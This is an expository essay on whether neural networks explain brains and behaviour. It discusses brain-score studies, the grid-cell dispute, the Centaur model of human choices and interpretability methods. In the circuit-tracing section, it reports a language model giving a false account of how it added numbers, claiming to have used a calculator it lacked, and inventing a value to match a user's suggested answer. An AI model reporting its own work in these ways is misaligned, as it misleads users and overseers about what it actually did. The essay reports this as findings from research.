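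Over all 5,778 sentence pairs, the models performed fairly similarly, since most pairs differ in their words. The 918 pairs within sets were harder. On those, the correlation with the language network was −0.204 for a model that averaged the words, −0.045 on average for five transformers, and 0.070 for a model that labels each word with its role, such as the one acting or the one acted on. A negative correlation means that pairs more alike in the model tend to be less alike in the brain. Fodor and colleagues had predicted the order of these three results.

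The experiment is better designed than most brain-score studies, but its result is harder to interpret than it first appears. A correlation of 0.070 is very small. People's ratings of sentence similarity barely correlated with the brain data, so it isn't clear that the scanner was measuring meaning as people understand it. In the reports published with *When word order matters*, one reviewer noted that the models with explicit structure matched visual areas best, and that their match elsewhere shrank when the researchers controlled for activity in those areas. The reviewer also noted that a transformer did best when all the sentences were included.

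Fodor and colleagues also stress that transformers can represent who did what. When they asked GPT-4 to rate how similar two sentences were, its ratings correlated at 0.838 with people's on the difficult pairs. The winning model also used GPT-4 to label the roles. The mismatch with the brain was in the single set of numbers that summarises a sentence. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion about four language models. The models' overall representations of a sentence barely reflected who did what to whom, but some of their attention heads, the components that pass information between words, tracked it well. A network may therefore have the right information in a part that was not compared with the brain.

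### The grid-cell dispute

In the cases so far, researchers measured a resemblance between a network and a brain. Research on grid cells seemed to offer stronger evidence, a network that had developed part of the brain's design without having it built in. Each grid cell fires at regularly spaced places that form a pattern of triangles. Neuroscientists had long suspected that these cells help with path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements.

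In 2018 two teams, one of them at DeepMind, trained recurrent networks on path integration and found units that fired in grid-like patterns. In DeepMind's network, about a quarter of the units in one layer did. Neither team had trained its networks to produce grids. Grids seemed to be a good solution to path integration, which would explain why brains have them. In 2019 Ben Sorscher, Ganguli and colleagues added a mathematical theory of when triangular grids should appear.

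Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested this in 2022 by training more than 11,000 networks with different settings. The networks almost always learned to track their position, but they almost never developed grids unless the researchers made particular choices about the training.

The most important choice was the form in which the networks had to output their position. In many of these studies, they predicted the activity of simulated place cells, each of which is most active at one spot. A modeller can make this activity fall away smoothly in every direction, like a hill, or subtract a wider hill from a narrow one, so that the cell is suppressed in a ring around its spot. Networks often developed grids when the simulated cells had this suppressed ring, but not when they had plain hills.

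Sorscher's theory explains the difference. One can build any pattern of activity across a room by adding up ripples of different spacings. A plain hill consists mostly of the broadest ripples, and subtracting a wider hill removes these. If the wider hill is twice as wide and has the same volume, the strength of each ripple is:

*S*(*k*) = e^(−*k*²/2) − e^(−2*k*²)

Here *k* measures how tightly packed the ripples are relative to the width of the narrow hill. *S* is 0 for the broadest ripples, rises to about 0.47 when *k* is 0.96, and falls again for finer ones. The network therefore favours ripples of one spacing, about 6.5 times the width of the narrow hill. These ripples can run in any direction. Two sets at right angles make a pattern of squares, and three sets at 60 degrees to one another make triangles. Requiring that units, like neurons, never have negative activity makes the network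 favour triangles.

The formula also shows why Schaeffer and colleagues objected. If the modeller makes the narrow hill 20 centimetres wide, the ripples are about 1.3 metres apart, and at 40 centimetres they are about 2.6 metres apart. The grid's scale therefore comes from the width the modeller chose, and the network didn't predict it. Schaeffer and colleagues added that real place cells don't have such a neat suppressed ring, that the areas where they are active vary in size, and that many are active in several places. When they made the simulated cells more realistic in these ways, the grids tended to disappear.

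Sorscher, Ganguli and colleagues replied that the results from the 11,000 networks confirmed their theory. Grids appeared under the conditions the theory predicted, and many of the failures came from settings where it predicted no grids. They argued that counting those failures made a predictable result look fragile. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that this reply conceded their point, because the conditions concern the simulated place cells and have little to do with path integration.

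I think Schaeffer's side is right about the original claim, since a network can solve the task without grids. Sorscher's theory still supports the narrower claim that a system will tend to form triangular grids if it has to produce a certain kind of place code with activity that can't be negative. That would explain real grid cells only if something in the brain imposes such a code, and recordings of place cells could help settle whether it does.

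The dispute also shows that a resemblance can easily mislead people who see only the successful networks. If only a few settings out of thousands produce grids, and modellers publish only those, the resemblance looks like a discovery about brains even though the modellers partly selected for it.

### Telling shared mechanism from shared statistics

In November 2026, the neuroscientists Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether AI models that predict brain activity will also help to explain it, and whether an explanation requires a model of the body (The Transmitter, *Future of AI brain models sparks debate*, 2026). The answer matters to several teams that are spending tens of millions of dollars in the hope that networks trained on brain recordings will keep improving with more data, as language models did.

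More data would help with some of the problems above. Longer recordings make it easier to hold out whole stories, and larger groups make small differences between models easier to detect. But adding more photographs of the same kind would do little to separate the effects of shape and texture if particular shapes and textures usually occur together.

The question about the body is hard to settle with the brain scores researchers usually collect. A volunteer lies still and reads, or a monkey looks at pictures, and neither has to act on what they see. A network without a body can do well on such a test even if much of the brain's work is controlling movement. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* describes realistic simulated bodies for rats, mice and flies, though most are still basic. With these, researchers could run a different test, such as connecting a network to a simulated rat and comparing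 the network's activity with recordings from a real rat doing the same thing.

Researchers also need experiments in which networks with different mechanisms would give different results. Kriegeskorte's laboratory found that very different networks predicted activity in visual areas equally well. The Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026) describes how he now wants to make models disagree. If two networks give the same predictions for ordinary photographs, researchers can search for images on which they differ and show those to people, because at least one of the networks has to be wrong about them.

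Another approach is to use a stricter test. A course at Stanford (2026) teaches a "NeuroAI Turing test", in which a network should resemble a brain as closely as one brain resembles another, in its internal activity as well as its behaviour. *Only Brains Align with Brains* adds that a model of one brain region should also reproduce that region's relationships with other regions. Suppose activity in one person's V4, a visual area, predicts activity in another person's V4 with a correlation of 0.8, but activity in a motion area with a correlation of only 0.3. A network layer that predicts both at 0.8 matches V4's activity but isn't much like V4, because it predicts the motion area far better than V4 does. The relationships between regions were very stable from one person to the next, but even top-ranked networks often failed to reproduce them. The paper concludes that researchers should set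 different standards for a useful tool and for a model of how vision works.

The most informative tests change the model. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, suggests altering AI models to learn from them, as biologists do with fruit flies. For example, *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trained a language model to stop matching the brain activity of people reading *Harry Potter*. Its match fell significantly for six of the readers, but its ability to predict words did not change significantly. Predicting words well therefore doesn't require a network to match brain activity, at least as this test measures the match. The network might still contain the same information in a form that a linear mapping can't recover.

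To test directly for a shared mechanism, researchers would have to interfere with both the brain and the network. They could silence a small patch of a monkey's visual cortex and record which objects the monkey begins to confuse, then disable the network units that best predict that patch's activity and check whether the network confuses the same objects. If the brain and the network had only learned the same regularities in photographs, there would be no particular reason to expect the same mistakes after corresponding damage.

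## Whether predicting human choices explains them

In 2025 a large team used records of people's choices to train Centaur, a language model that predicts what people will choose in almost any experiment that researchers can describe in words. It usually predicts better than the theories psychologists had written for those experiments, but many psychologists deny that it explains anything.

### Newell's complaint

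In 1973 Allen Newell complained that psychologists were collecting separate findings, each with its own small model, and had no theory to join them. One group could spend decades studying how people search a memorised list, and another how they compare two shapes, without either finding out how a single mind does both. *Not Even Wrong* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2025) describes Newell's remedy, a unified theory of cognition, in which one set of mechanisms explains results from many experiments. The best-known attempts are Soar and ACT-R, programs with built-in parts such as memories and rules for acting on them. But as Oh and Gobet point out, new components typically have to be added for each new kind of experiment.

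Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, share Newell's complaint. They write that prospect theory offers insight into how people make choices, but none into how people learn, plan or explore. Unlike Newell's followers, they set out to predict behaviour in every domain first and to translate the result into a theory later.

### One choice as text

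Binz and colleagues built Centaur by *fine-tuning* Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with 70 billion weights. Fine-tuning means training a network further on a smaller, specific body of data. Their dataset, Psych-101, covers 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The researchers rewrote each experiment as text by hand, with one document per participant containing the instructions and everything that participant did. They kept Llama's own weights fixed and trained a set of added weights, equal in number to 0.15% of the originals.

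In one experiment, people chose repeatedly among four options, labelled L, G, O and U, which gave changing numbers of points. One participant pressed L for 84 points, G for 90, O for 53 and U for 24. Psych-101 records each choice in a sentence stating the key and the points, with marks around the key to show that a person chose it.

To predict the fifth choice, Centaur receives the text up to where the next letter belongs and assigns a probability to each letter. Suppose it gives G 70%, L 20% and the other two 5% each. The participant pressed G, so the error is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. If they had pressed U, the error would have been −ln 0.05, or about 3. Training adjusts the extra weights to reduce these errors, but not errors on the rest of the text, such as the number of points. To predict the sixth choice, Centaur receives the same text plus the participant's real fifth choice and its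 reward.

The paper's preprint, *Centaur: a foundation model of human cognition* (2024), reports average errors in this experiment for predicting the choices of people left out of the training. The error was 0.70 for Centaur, 0.88 for Llama without fine-tuning, and 0.90 for a standard learning model. An average error of 0.70 corresponds to giving the person's actual choice a probability of about 50%, and 0.90 corresponds to about 41%. Guessing at random would give it 25%.

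### New participants, altered tasks and brain recordings

The team trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in Psych-101 and tested it on the rest. Its average error was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for the specialised cognitive models. These errors correspond to probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57%. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one experiment.

The comparison favoured Centaur in one respect. The team fitted each cognitive model with a single set of parameters for everybody, whereas Centaur receives a person's earlier choices as input and can adjust to that person. In two experiments in the preprint, the team removed this advantage by having Centaur predict each response without the others as input. Centaur then did only about as well as the cognitive models and reached roughly half of the estimated noise ceiling.

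The researchers next tested Centaur on altered tasks. In the two-step task, a participant looks for treasure by picking one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes to the other. Suppose a ship lands on its less usual planet and the participant finds treasure. Someone who just repeats rewarded choices will take the same ship again, while someone who plans will take the other, because it usually goes to that planet. Psych-101 includes this version of the task but not the altered one, which replaces the spaceships with magic carpets. On the altered version, Centaur's error was 0.51, compared with 0.61 for the specialised model.

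Centaur also did well on a choice among three options, with an error of 0.42. The specialised model's error was 0.98, barely better than the 1.10 expected from guessing. The task was only a modest change for Centaur, since Psych-101 already contained tasks with two options and with four. A harder test used logic questions from a law school admission test, because the team had kept logical reasoning out of the training data. Fine-tuning reduced the error from 1.92 to 1.65, but there was no cognitive model to compare this result with.

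Other researchers have since tested Centaur on tasks much less like those it was trained on. In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) used nine studies in which people read computer code and, for example, worked out its output or rated its readability. Centaur predicted people's responses more closely than Llama did. It also gained more from the code and task descriptions than Llama did, and depended less on earlier answers.

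The evidence from brains is weaker. Binz and colleagues fitted encoding models to scans of 94 people doing the two-step task, and Centaur's internal activity predicted the scans better than Llama's did. But the best predictions were for the left motor cortex. The preprint suggests this is because people pressed the buttons with their right hands and Centaur is good at predicting their button presses. On the six-word sentences from Tuckute and colleagues' study, fine-tuning raised the correlation by only 0.007.

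Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) report in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* that language models without this fine-tuning can match the brain recordings about as closely. Some models given only a description of the two-step task also predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did.

### Correcting a readable model

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur to improve a theory that people can read. They used a product-choice task like AutoCog's, in which four experts rated each product positively or negatively. They first asked another language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the participants' choices. It proposed that participants pick the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, follow the most reliable expert. This rule fitted better than the three standard strategies. On the Akaike information criterion, which works much like the Bayesian one, the rule scored 181.7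 and Centaur scored 72.5, where lower is better.

To find what the rule had missed, they used *scientific regret minimisation*, a method that Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths published in 2020. It compares the probabilities the two models gave each choice. If Centaur gave a choice 95% and the rule gave it 20%, the gap is ln(0.95/0.2), or about 1.6. A large gap marks a predictable choice that the rule can't account for. If both models had given it 20%, the participant might have been careless, and the theorist would have no reason to change the rule.

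The choices with large gaps had something in common. People had picked the product with fewer positive ratings, but a more reliable expert had liked it. The researchers therefore replaced the either-or rule with a weighted average:

*V* = *σ*(*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ + 0.25*x*₃ + 0.125*x*₄) + (1 − *σ*)(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄)

Each *x* is 1 if the corresponding expert likes the product and 0 otherwise, starting with the most reliable expert. *σ* lies between 0 and 1 and differs from person to person. Suppose only the first expert likes product A, while the second and third like B. DeepSeek-R1's rule always favours B. In the new model, A is worth 1 and B is worth 2 − 1.25*σ*, so people with a *σ* above 0.8 prefer A. The new model scored 71.7, about the same as Centaur.

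To use this method, researchers normally have to train a network on a large dataset from the same experiment, but fewer than a hundred people had taken part in this one. Centaur made the analysis possible, and the result doesn't depend on whether Centaur chooses products the way people do.

### Behaviour that no person could show

Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues object in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025) that nobody had given Centaur a severe test, one that a wrong model would probably fail. When they changed the experiments or gave absurd instructions, Centaur behaved in "wildly implausible" ways. It recalled 256 digits, according to a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *The Human Mind in Software It Is Alive* (2025), whereas people usually recall about seven. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* adds that its reaction times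 were unlike people's.

Psych-101 presents the digit test as text, which helps explain this result. The digits stay in Centaur's input while it answers, so it can copy them, whereas a person has to remember them. Orr and colleagues also object that nobody has given people the text versions of the experiments, so the comparison is between two different tests. Centaur still predicts the original digit data well, with an error of 0.55 against 0.94 for the comparison model. The original experimenters had no reason to show anyone hundreds of digits, so Centaur's training gave it little chance to learn the limits of human memory.

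*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Centaur can stand in for a participant. Predicting someone's next choice from their earlier ones is easier than simulating a whole session. Suppose a person chooses one option for 50 trials and then, after the rewards swap, chooses the other for 50. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice is right 98 times out of 99, but the same rule never switches when it runs on its own choices.

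Centaur showed a milder form of this problem. When the rewards swapped, it adapted only weakly, and in some runs it never changed its choice. Llama adapted better, although it had predicted the choices less well. But those choices came from a simulated learner, so this part of the study doesn't compare Centaur with people directly. Human data were available for the other two tasks. The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which wasn't in Centaur's training data, requires people to discover a rule and notice when it changes. Centaur made many more errors on it than people do.

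The horizon task was designed to reveal how people's behaviour changes when they have more choices left. People choose between two options, and they explore more with six choices left than with one. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's choices did not show this effect. Binz and colleagues had run Centaur on the same task and reported that it behaved much like people, earning an average of 54.1 points against their 52.8 and exploring to a similar degree. The two teams measured different things. A simulated participant can earn a human score without changing its behaviour as people do when more choices remain.

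A simulated participant may still be good enough to help develop theories. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) describes agents that developed theories from fifty experiments on Centaur, each with 25 simulated participants. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people, and report that theories from simulated data can generalise to humans. If that holds for other tasks, psychologists could use Centaur to narrow down their theories before recruiting anyone.

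### Whether Centaur uses the task

A model could predict choices without using any information about the task. People repeat themselves, alternate and fall into habits, so a list of someone's past key presses helps to predict the next one. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, checked whether Centaur was doing this on the four tasks where it had performed best. They removed the instructions in one condition, replaced them with an instruction to always press J in another, and left only the keys the person had pressed in a third.

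Centaur did worse in every condition, but it still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or false, and on two of the four when it had only the keys. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

Their results support a weaker conclusion. Even without instructions, the text describes every trial, including what the person earned, so a reader could often work out the task. The false instruction is also an odd test for a model that was trained to predict people, not to obey orders. If the record shows someone pressing other keys after being told to press only J, the sensible prediction is that they will keep ignoring the instruction. In Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, an outside researcher said that Liu and Ding had done enough to "shift the burden of proof"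 but had not refuted the wider programme.

Oh and Gobet then ran a more detailed test. They trained smaller models on Psych-101, removed different kinds of information in 27 experiments, and calculated how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

*R* = (ln *k* − *E*_reduced) / (ln *k* − *E*_full)

Here *k* is the number of options and *E* is the average error on either the reduced or the full text. With two options, ln *k* is about 0.69. If removing the instructions raises the error from 0.44 to 0.48, *R* is 0.21/0.25, or 0.84.

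The average without instructions was 0.84, so removing them made little difference. When Oh and Gobet also replaced the details of each trial with vague phrases such as "some points" or "a shape", *R* fell to −0.12, which is worse than guessing. With only the past choices, it was −0.26. The models therefore depend on what participants saw and the feedback they got. Some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar wording, since a model that only lacked information could have guessed and scored zero.

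Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This barely changed the models' predictions in an experiment where people picked the odd one out of three objects and each set was unrelated to the last. It did change them in an experiment where each offer of money depended on the person's previous answer. This is good evidence against the idea that such models only continue a pattern of key presses, though the tests used smaller relatives of Centaur, not Centaur itself.

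### What the small models show

Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion weights. For new participants in familiar experiments, size hardly mattered. A model with 0.6 billion weights could match a reproduction of Centaur, which is more than a hundred times larger, if the researchers trained enough extra weights. Fine-tuning reduced the average error by about 0.19. In one family of models, increasing the size from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights reduced it by only another 0.02.

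Model size mattered much more on 18 experiments from outside Psych-101. Among eight comparable models, errors ranged from 0.79 to 1.03, and the largest model in each family did best. All fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning on the familiar experiments, but only three did so on the new ones.

These results make Centaur's accuracy on familiar experiments weaker evidence that it is a general model of the mind. The predictable part of people's choices in these experiments is apparently simple enough for a small network to learn, and much of the rest may be noise. Larger models had about the same advantage on new experiments before fine-tuning as after it, so much of their ability to handle new experiments probably comes from their original training text rather than the psychology data.

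More participants in the same experiments would add little, because the gains were already shrinking. A wider range of experiments might help more. Psych-101 mostly covers learning and decision-making, its participants are mainly Western, and it leaves out anything that researchers can't put into words. ArnoldIT quotes the cognitive scientist Federico Adolfi, who called the dataset's 160 experiments "a grain of sand in the infinite pool of cognition". A successor dataset, Psych-201, is three and a half times as large.

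Both datasets follow each person through only one experiment, so they can't show whether someone who is cautious with money is also cautious in other tasks. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) addresses this by fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model first on Psych-101 and then on data for modelling individuals across tasks.

Oh and Gobet write that their models "explain nothing about how a choice is generated". They recommend using the models to estimate noise ceilings, and only for the kinds of experiment in the training data.

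### Newell's criteria

Newell also listed criteria for a unified theory, and the preprint claims that Centaur is the first model to meet most of them. It awards Centaur nine of the twelve. Two of the others are that the system should arise through evolution and through development, about which Centaur makes no claims. Orr and colleagues dispute most of the nine:

| Criterion | The preprint's case | Orr and colleagues' objection |
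|---|---|---|
| Respond flexibly to almost any environment | Centaur predicts people in many experiments | Training was flexible, but the finished model is fixed |
| Operate in real time | It simulates a 20-minute session in about 30 minutes | Its speed depends on the computer, and it gives no duration for any mental step |
| Learn from its environment | It does well in experiments that involve learning | Its weights no longer change |
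| Be realisable in a brain | Its activity predicts brain recordings | Nobody has matched its parts to the brain's |

The objection about learning is only partly right. Centaur's weights are fixed, but its predictions change during a session as more rewards appear in the text. The objection about time is stronger, because a theory of thinking should explain why some decisions take people longer than others.

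Orr and colleagues mainly argue that a theory has to rule things out. No serious theory of memory is compatible with people remembering long lists better than short ones. But if Centaur had been fine-tuned on data from imaginary people who did, it would probably have learned to predict them too. Orr and colleagues therefore call Centaur a step towards a "model of behavior sans cognition". Olivia Guest similarly told The New York Times (2025) that prediction was "a red herring" because no theory of cognition had gone into building Centaur.

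Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on a game in which participants guess another player's moves. Like people, Centaur did much better when the other player was human (64% correct) than when it was an artificial agent (35%). This shows that the finished model has some human limitations. Binz and colleagues might offer the result as a reply to Orr and colleagues, but it doesn't answer their question about what the method could have fitted.

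Binz and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to any of these critics, though Binz gave Namazova's team feedback. In the Centaur paper, they concede part of the critics' argument by saying that the next step is to translate the model into a unified theory.

### Describing behaviour and describing the process

A *descriptive model* predicts what people will choose in a given situation, and it is correct if its predictions are. A *process model* also specifies the steps by which people arrive at a choice, so it can be wrong even when it predicts every choice correctly. Gamboa (2023), in *On Cognitive Modeling and Other Minds*, argues that fitting a process model to behaviour is not, on its own, strong evidence that the process occurs. For example, the corrected model of product choice could fit people's choices whether they weigh all four ratings every time or follow the best expert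 on some choices and count the ratings on others.

Da Pelo and colleagues use the term "ascription fallacy" for concluding that a system works by human-like mechanisms because its behaviour is human-level. The risk is especially high with Centaur because its makers trained it to match human choices, and such a match is weaker evidence of human-like mechanisms than one that arises without that training.

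In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models wrote more before answering the problems that took people longer, even though nobody had trained the models on human solving times. Difficulty alone could explain this, as Vankov and colleagues objected, so a test for a shared process would need problems that are hard by one method and easy by another.

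Binz and colleagues also predicted response times, which were not in Centaur's training data. Statistical models based on Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variance, compared with 77% for the cognitive models. But Centaur doesn't take longer to make a difficult choice. The researchers based the link between uncertainty and time on Hick's law, an old finding that people respond more slowly when they are less certain what to do.

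Recording which information people look at could help test whether Centaur is a process model. In the product experiment, researchers could hide the ratings and have people click to reveal each one. Someone who follows the best expert can stop at the first rating on which the products differ, while someone who counts needs all four. If a person never looks at the fourth rating, it can't influence their choice. Researchers could then change that rating in the text they give Centaur, leaving out the record of the person's clicks, and see whether its prediction for that person changes. If it does, Centaur is using information that the person didn't use.

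Centaur would also have to show the same limits as people in experiments it wasn't trained on. For example, researchers could fine-tune a new version without any memory experiments and test how many digits it recalls. A limit of about seven would be striking, but there is little reason to expect one while the digits remain in its input.

The most direct evidence would come from inside the model. In the four-option experiment, Centaur might keep a running value for each key. If researchers found a pattern of activity that seemed to represent the value of the U key, they could increase it and check whether Centaur then gave U a higher probability. If it did, that would show that Centaur uses such a value. To show that people do too, researchers would still need evidence from people, such as brain recordings in which a similar value rises and falls with each reward.

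## Whether interpretability can turn a network into an explanation

A network that predicts people's choices or brain activity gives researchers a second system they don't understand. Ellie Pavlick, who works in computer science and cognitive science at Brown University, objects in *AI foundation models may revolutionize neuroscience, Brown researchers say* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2026) that "you can't explain one black box with another black box".

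Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, compare such networks to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the movements of the planets well from a false theory. They also describe models trained on orbits simulated with Newton's laws. The models predicted the orbits accurately but failed at related physics tasks, so they had apparently not learned the laws. If a network can predict accurately without learning a mechanism that simple, then success at predicting brain activity is weak evidence that a network has learned the brain's mechanism.

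Their remedy is *interpretability*, research into what a trained network's internal parts represent and do. Pavlick told The Brown Daily Herald that a theory of the AI system would be an interesting candidate theory of people. She thinks it "extremely unlikely" that AI does exactly what humans do, but also fairly unlikely that the two have nothing in common.

This plan makes sense only if networks are easier to understand than brains. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) that they are much easier. Researchers can record and alter every unit, rerun the network, and read the strength of every connection. A network can also have far fewer parts to study. The first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of InceptionV1, an image network, have about 1,000 distinct units because a convolutional network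 reuses each filter across the whole image. Two laboratories can also study the same unit years apart, whereas a neuroscientist loses a neuron when the probe comes out or the animal dies.

According to the notes to an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Olah, networks may even be a better way to study how our own minds work, partly because evolution and training often arrive at similar solutions. This reason is the few-solutions argument again, and it needs the same evidence here as for brain scores.

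Jonas and Kording had access to the microprocessor but still could not understand it, partly because they examined transistors one at a time when the useful parts to study were circuits such as adders. Interpretability researchers had a similar problem when they studied single units in neural networks.

### Features, dictionaries and circuits

Some units in image networks are easy to understand. One responds to cars by combining signals from units that respond to wheels in the lower part of the image. In language models, researchers found that most units respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, attributes this in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) to *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a pattern of activity across many of them. Such a pattern, called a *feature*, is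 mathematically a direction, because the units' activity stays in the same proportions as the concept gets stronger.

Suppose a network has only two units but needs to represent Texas, law and cooking. It could use these patterns:

| Concept | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 1 | 0 |
| Law | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Cooking | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neither unit represents a concept on its own. A passage about law sets the units to −0.5 and 0.87, and a passage about Texas law adds the patterns for Texas and law, giving 0.5 and 0.87. But if all three concepts occurred at once, their patterns would cancel and both units would be 0, as if none were present. Superposition therefore works only when few of the possible concepts are present at a time, which is usually true of text.

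Researchers who open a real network see the activity but not the table. To recover the table, they train a *sparse dictionary*, a list of directions that can rebuild the recorded activity from only a few entries at a time. The training reduces this quantity:

*E* = |*x* − (*f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …)|² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

Here *x* is the recorded activity, the *d*'s are directions of fixed length, and each *f* is the strength of one feature, which can't be negative. The first term measures how badly the dictionary rebuilds the activity. The second is a penalty for using many features, scaled by *λ*. In the example, strengths of 0, 1 and 0 rebuild the law passage exactly, but so do 1, 2 and 1, since equal amounts of all three patterns cancel. The first set has a total strength of 1 and the second a total of 4, so the first has the smaller penalty.

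Researchers don't specify in advance which concepts the dictionary should contain. They, or another AI system, read the passages in which a feature is strongest and label it. Amodei's examples include a feature for "genres of music that express discontent". Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, though Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts. Researchers can check a label by turning the feature up or down. When Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated conversations.

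A list of features doesn't explain how a network gets from a question to an answer. For that, researchers trace a *circuit*, the set of features that contribute to an answer and the connections through which they affect one another. *Circuit Tracing* introduced a method in which researchers train a more readable substitute for part of the network, run a prompt through it, and calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers the activity of the others.

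In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. They prompted it for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the traced circuit, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin operated at the same time.

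The substitute might not work the way the original model does, so the team treated the circuit as a hypothesis and tested it on the original. They suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a question about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, replacing Texas with California in the intermediate step should not have produced California's capital.

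### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku does sums partly by looking things up and partly by estimating. Lindsey and colleagues found that it adds 36 and 59 along two paths at once:

1. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
2. The other path fixes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

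Together these give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5, without the model having to carry a 1. The estimate can be rough, because anything between 90 and 100 would give the same answer.

The second path depends on a memorised table of single-digit sums, which many people also have. The same feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In one case, the model was predicting the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal. The year before the journal's first volume ended in 9, so the year of volume 36 had to end in 5 (9 + 6 = 15), and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model had evidently learned a reusable step and not just the answers to particular sums.

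The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the same features as before were active when the model produced its answer. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, while its method of adding developed as training gradually adjusted its weights, and nothing in that training required the explanation to match the method.

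People also learn their explanations partly from other people. A child learns how to carry in addition and how to describe it in the same lesson. An adult who has since picked up a quicker way of adding might still give the explanation from school, and might believe it. The study makes this more plausible because it shows that a system can reach a correct answer one way and fluently give a standard explanation that describes another.

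It can't show that people do this. A child who writes a small 1 above the tens column is carrying, whereas the model had only been trained on descriptions of it. The model also gave its explanation afterwards, while the volunteers in Newell and Simon's experiments talked as they worked. Some of the model's accounts of its work were accurate. When it had to find the square root of 0.64 as one step in a longer problem, it did the calculation it described. When it needed the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. In another version, the user suggested a final answer, and the model worked backwards from it to make up a value for the cosine.

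Researchers can look inside a network to find out which kind of account they have, but with people they would have to rely on response times and errors. Someone who carries should take longer over 36 + 59 than over 32 + 57, which needs no carrying. If they forget to carry the 1 in the first sum, they will get 85. Someone who combines an estimate with a last digit has no reason to be slower on the first sum, and a poor estimate could lead them to either 85 or 105.

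### A visual feature in networks and in mice

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that a mechanism interpretability researchers had found in AI was later found in mouse brains. If this is true, it would be a good example of what Pavlick hopes for. The claim probably rests on two pieces of vision research.

On the AI side, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units in one layer of InceptionV1. Each responds when an image has fine detail on one side and a coarse or blurry pattern on the other, as when a hummingbird's head is in focus against a soft background. Olah noticed them first. Similar units turned up in three other networks, always about 30% of the way through the layers. The researchers also worked out how the units are built from earlier ones, which detect fine detail or coarse patterns at any angle. The connections arrange these signals on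 opposite sides, and later units use the detectors' output to find the edges of objects.

The mouse half comes from *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex* (Ding, Tran and colleagues, 2023), whose final version appeared as *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026). The team, which includes Andreas Tolias, showed mice 5,100 photographs while recording from their first visual area. Overnight, they trained a network to predict each neuron's responses and used it to design 20 images per neuron that should all excite the neuron strongly but were as different from one another as possible. The next day they showed the new images to the same mice. Across 500 neurons, these images produced on average 75% of the response to the neuron's single best image, fairly close to the 85% the network had predicted.

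Many of the neurons divided their patch of the visual field into two parts, responding to any piece of a preferred texture in one part and only to one fixed pattern in the other. The texture part tended to respond best to finer detail. In a release from the University of Göttingen, Tolias says that the neurons respond to differences in texture or spatial frequency, which are "precisely the kinds of signals needed" to separate an object from its background.

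The order of discovery fits Amodei's statement, since the network units were found first. The mouse result is more convincing because the team used a general search for whatever excited each neuron. Gershman values this kind of convergence.

Both systems detect the same kind of signal, but "mechanism" is too strong a word for what the two studies have in common. The network researchers traced the connections that produce the signal. In mice, the evidence is mainly about which images excite a neuron, and neurons with quite different inputs could respond to the same images. The units and neurons also differ in their preferences. The network's units compare fine detail in general with coarse patterns in general, while a mouse neuron prefers a particular texture beside a particular pattern.

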